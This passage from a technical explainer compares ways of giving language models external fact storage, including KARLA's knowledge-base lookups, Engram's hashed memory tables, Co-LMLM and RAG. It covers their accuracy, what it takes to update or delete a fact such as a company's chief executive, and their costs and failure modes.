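Both of those designs require training a model from scratch. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) instead finetunes Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a knowledge base with 109 million facts. Each of 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. GPT-5 mini generated about 37,000 training paragraphs containing lookups. A tenth of the lookups return a failure signal instead of the value, to train the model to continue from its weights when a lookup fails.

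KARLA's smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered 78.6% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for the original Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. Putting all of a subject's triples in the small model's prompt, a form of RAG, gave 54.5%. Crespin and colleagues say KARLA also beat this form of RAG on biographies, but in their results it scored higher for only one of the four model sizes. KARLA's biographies did contain more claims.

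### Lookup tables inside the network

Some researchers have added trainable memories to the network itself. A memory layer resembles an MLP layer with far more keys and values, but it uses only the few values whose keys best match the input. This lets it store more without much extra computation.

Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, comes closer to a table lookup. It takes the last few tokens, such as "Space Needle", and calculates row numbers from them with a fixed formula called a hash. The vectors in those rows form a memory $e$. The network then compares $e$ with its current vector $h$ to decide how much of the memory to use. Leaving out some rescaling and a step that mixes nearby positions, it computes

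$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot W_Ke}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad r\leftarrow r+\alpha\,W_Ve$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $d$ is the length of $h$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices. If the memory doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, which slowed the model by less than 3%. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Engram raised the score on the MMLU exam by 3.4 points over a model of equal size and training compute. Scores on a set of reasoning tasks rose by 5 points, so the benefit doesn't come mainly from storing more facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to early layers no longer having to compute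 the meanings of common phrases.

Engram separates storage from computation, but its table would be of little use as a database. The rows contain trained numbers, several phrases can share a row, and the hash produces row numbers even for a phrase that never occurred in training. Feldman and colleagues note that people can't directly inspect or edit memories of this kind.

### Replacing a chief executive

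Suppose Omar Said replaces Anna Berg as chief executive of Tarn Foods. The table shows what an administrator would have to change in each system, judging by its design.

| System | What to change | What could still produce "Berg" |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | The documents about the company | An old document, or the weights |
| Limited memory model | Every row for the post, under any relation name | A row under another name, or a mention that the annotating model missed |
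| Co-LMLM | Every entry taken from a sentence about the post | Any entry left unchanged |
| KARLA | One row | The weights, if the lookup fails |
| Engram | Nothing readable, so the model needs more training | The weights and the memory table |

Changing a fact in KARLA is closest to an ordinary database update. Once the row has changed, every question that produces the right query returns the new name. The administrator has to replace the old row rather than add a second one, because KARLA picks at random when a query has several answers.

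Changing the row may not update other answers. KARLA's queries give a subject and a relation and return an object, so "Which company does Said run?" needs a row with Said as its subject. The database could search the existing row by object, but the model has learned to query only by subject and relation. Crespin and colleagues leave questions that need several lookups to future work. If a user asks about the company's strategy and the database has no entry for it, the model answers from its weights, which were trained while Berg was running the company.

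The retrieved name will often differ from the one stored in the weights, especially for a well-known company. Crespin and colleagues tested such conflicts by replacing the facts of 400 entities in the database with those of other entities. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's leader and population. KARLA gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 direct questions, while the original model, with the same facts in its prompt, did so for 87.3%. For the most popular quarter of entities, the figures were 95.6% and 77.8%, which suggests that the model is less likely to follow the prompt when its weights hold a familiar answer.

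In one case, the prompt gave Bulgaria's date of creation as 1 January 1993, but the model answered 1 January 1946, which was not the real date either. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have worked better. They also used a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The problem may therefore be smaller in current chat models than this result suggests.

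KARLA handles updates much better than deletions. If the administrator deletes the row for Tarn Foods, the lookup fails, but the model can still answer "Berg" from its weights. When every lookup failed, the 8-billion-weight KARLA model scored 27.2% on PopQA, almost the same as Qwen3 before finetuning, so its old knowledge was intact. The software can at least mark which words came from the database and which from the weights.

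### Costs and gaps

Every lookup takes time. Not counting the search itself, Feldman and colleagues measured 2.2 milliseconds to form a vector query and 28.6 milliseconds for a version of their model that wrote out a question. Their largest index has 2.2 billion entries, and they had to compress the vectors heavily to fit it in memory.

The database also has to contain the fact. Co-LMLM predicted general web text poorly with an index built only from Wikipedia and much better once the index included web pages. Storing facts as triples limits the database further, because triples suit birth dates and the names of chief executives but not the reasons a merger failed. RAG can supply a whole passage about the merger. Feldman and colleagues found that adding RAG to Co-LMLM raised accuracy on all four sets of short factual questions and statements they tested.

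Even when a fact is stored outside the weights, the model has to look it up at the right moment and find the right entry. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32, failed to look up the fact in 12, and misused a correct result in one. Some questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model named Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

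Forming a query takes knowledge too. Someone who has never heard of 9-hydroxyrisperidone wouldn't know whether to look up its population or its side effects. KARLA addresses this by adding a short description of each entity from the database. Without the descriptions, the smallest model's PopQA score fell from 78.6% to 56.0%. The descriptions help only because the weights already hold some general knowledge, such as that drugs have side effects and cities have populations.
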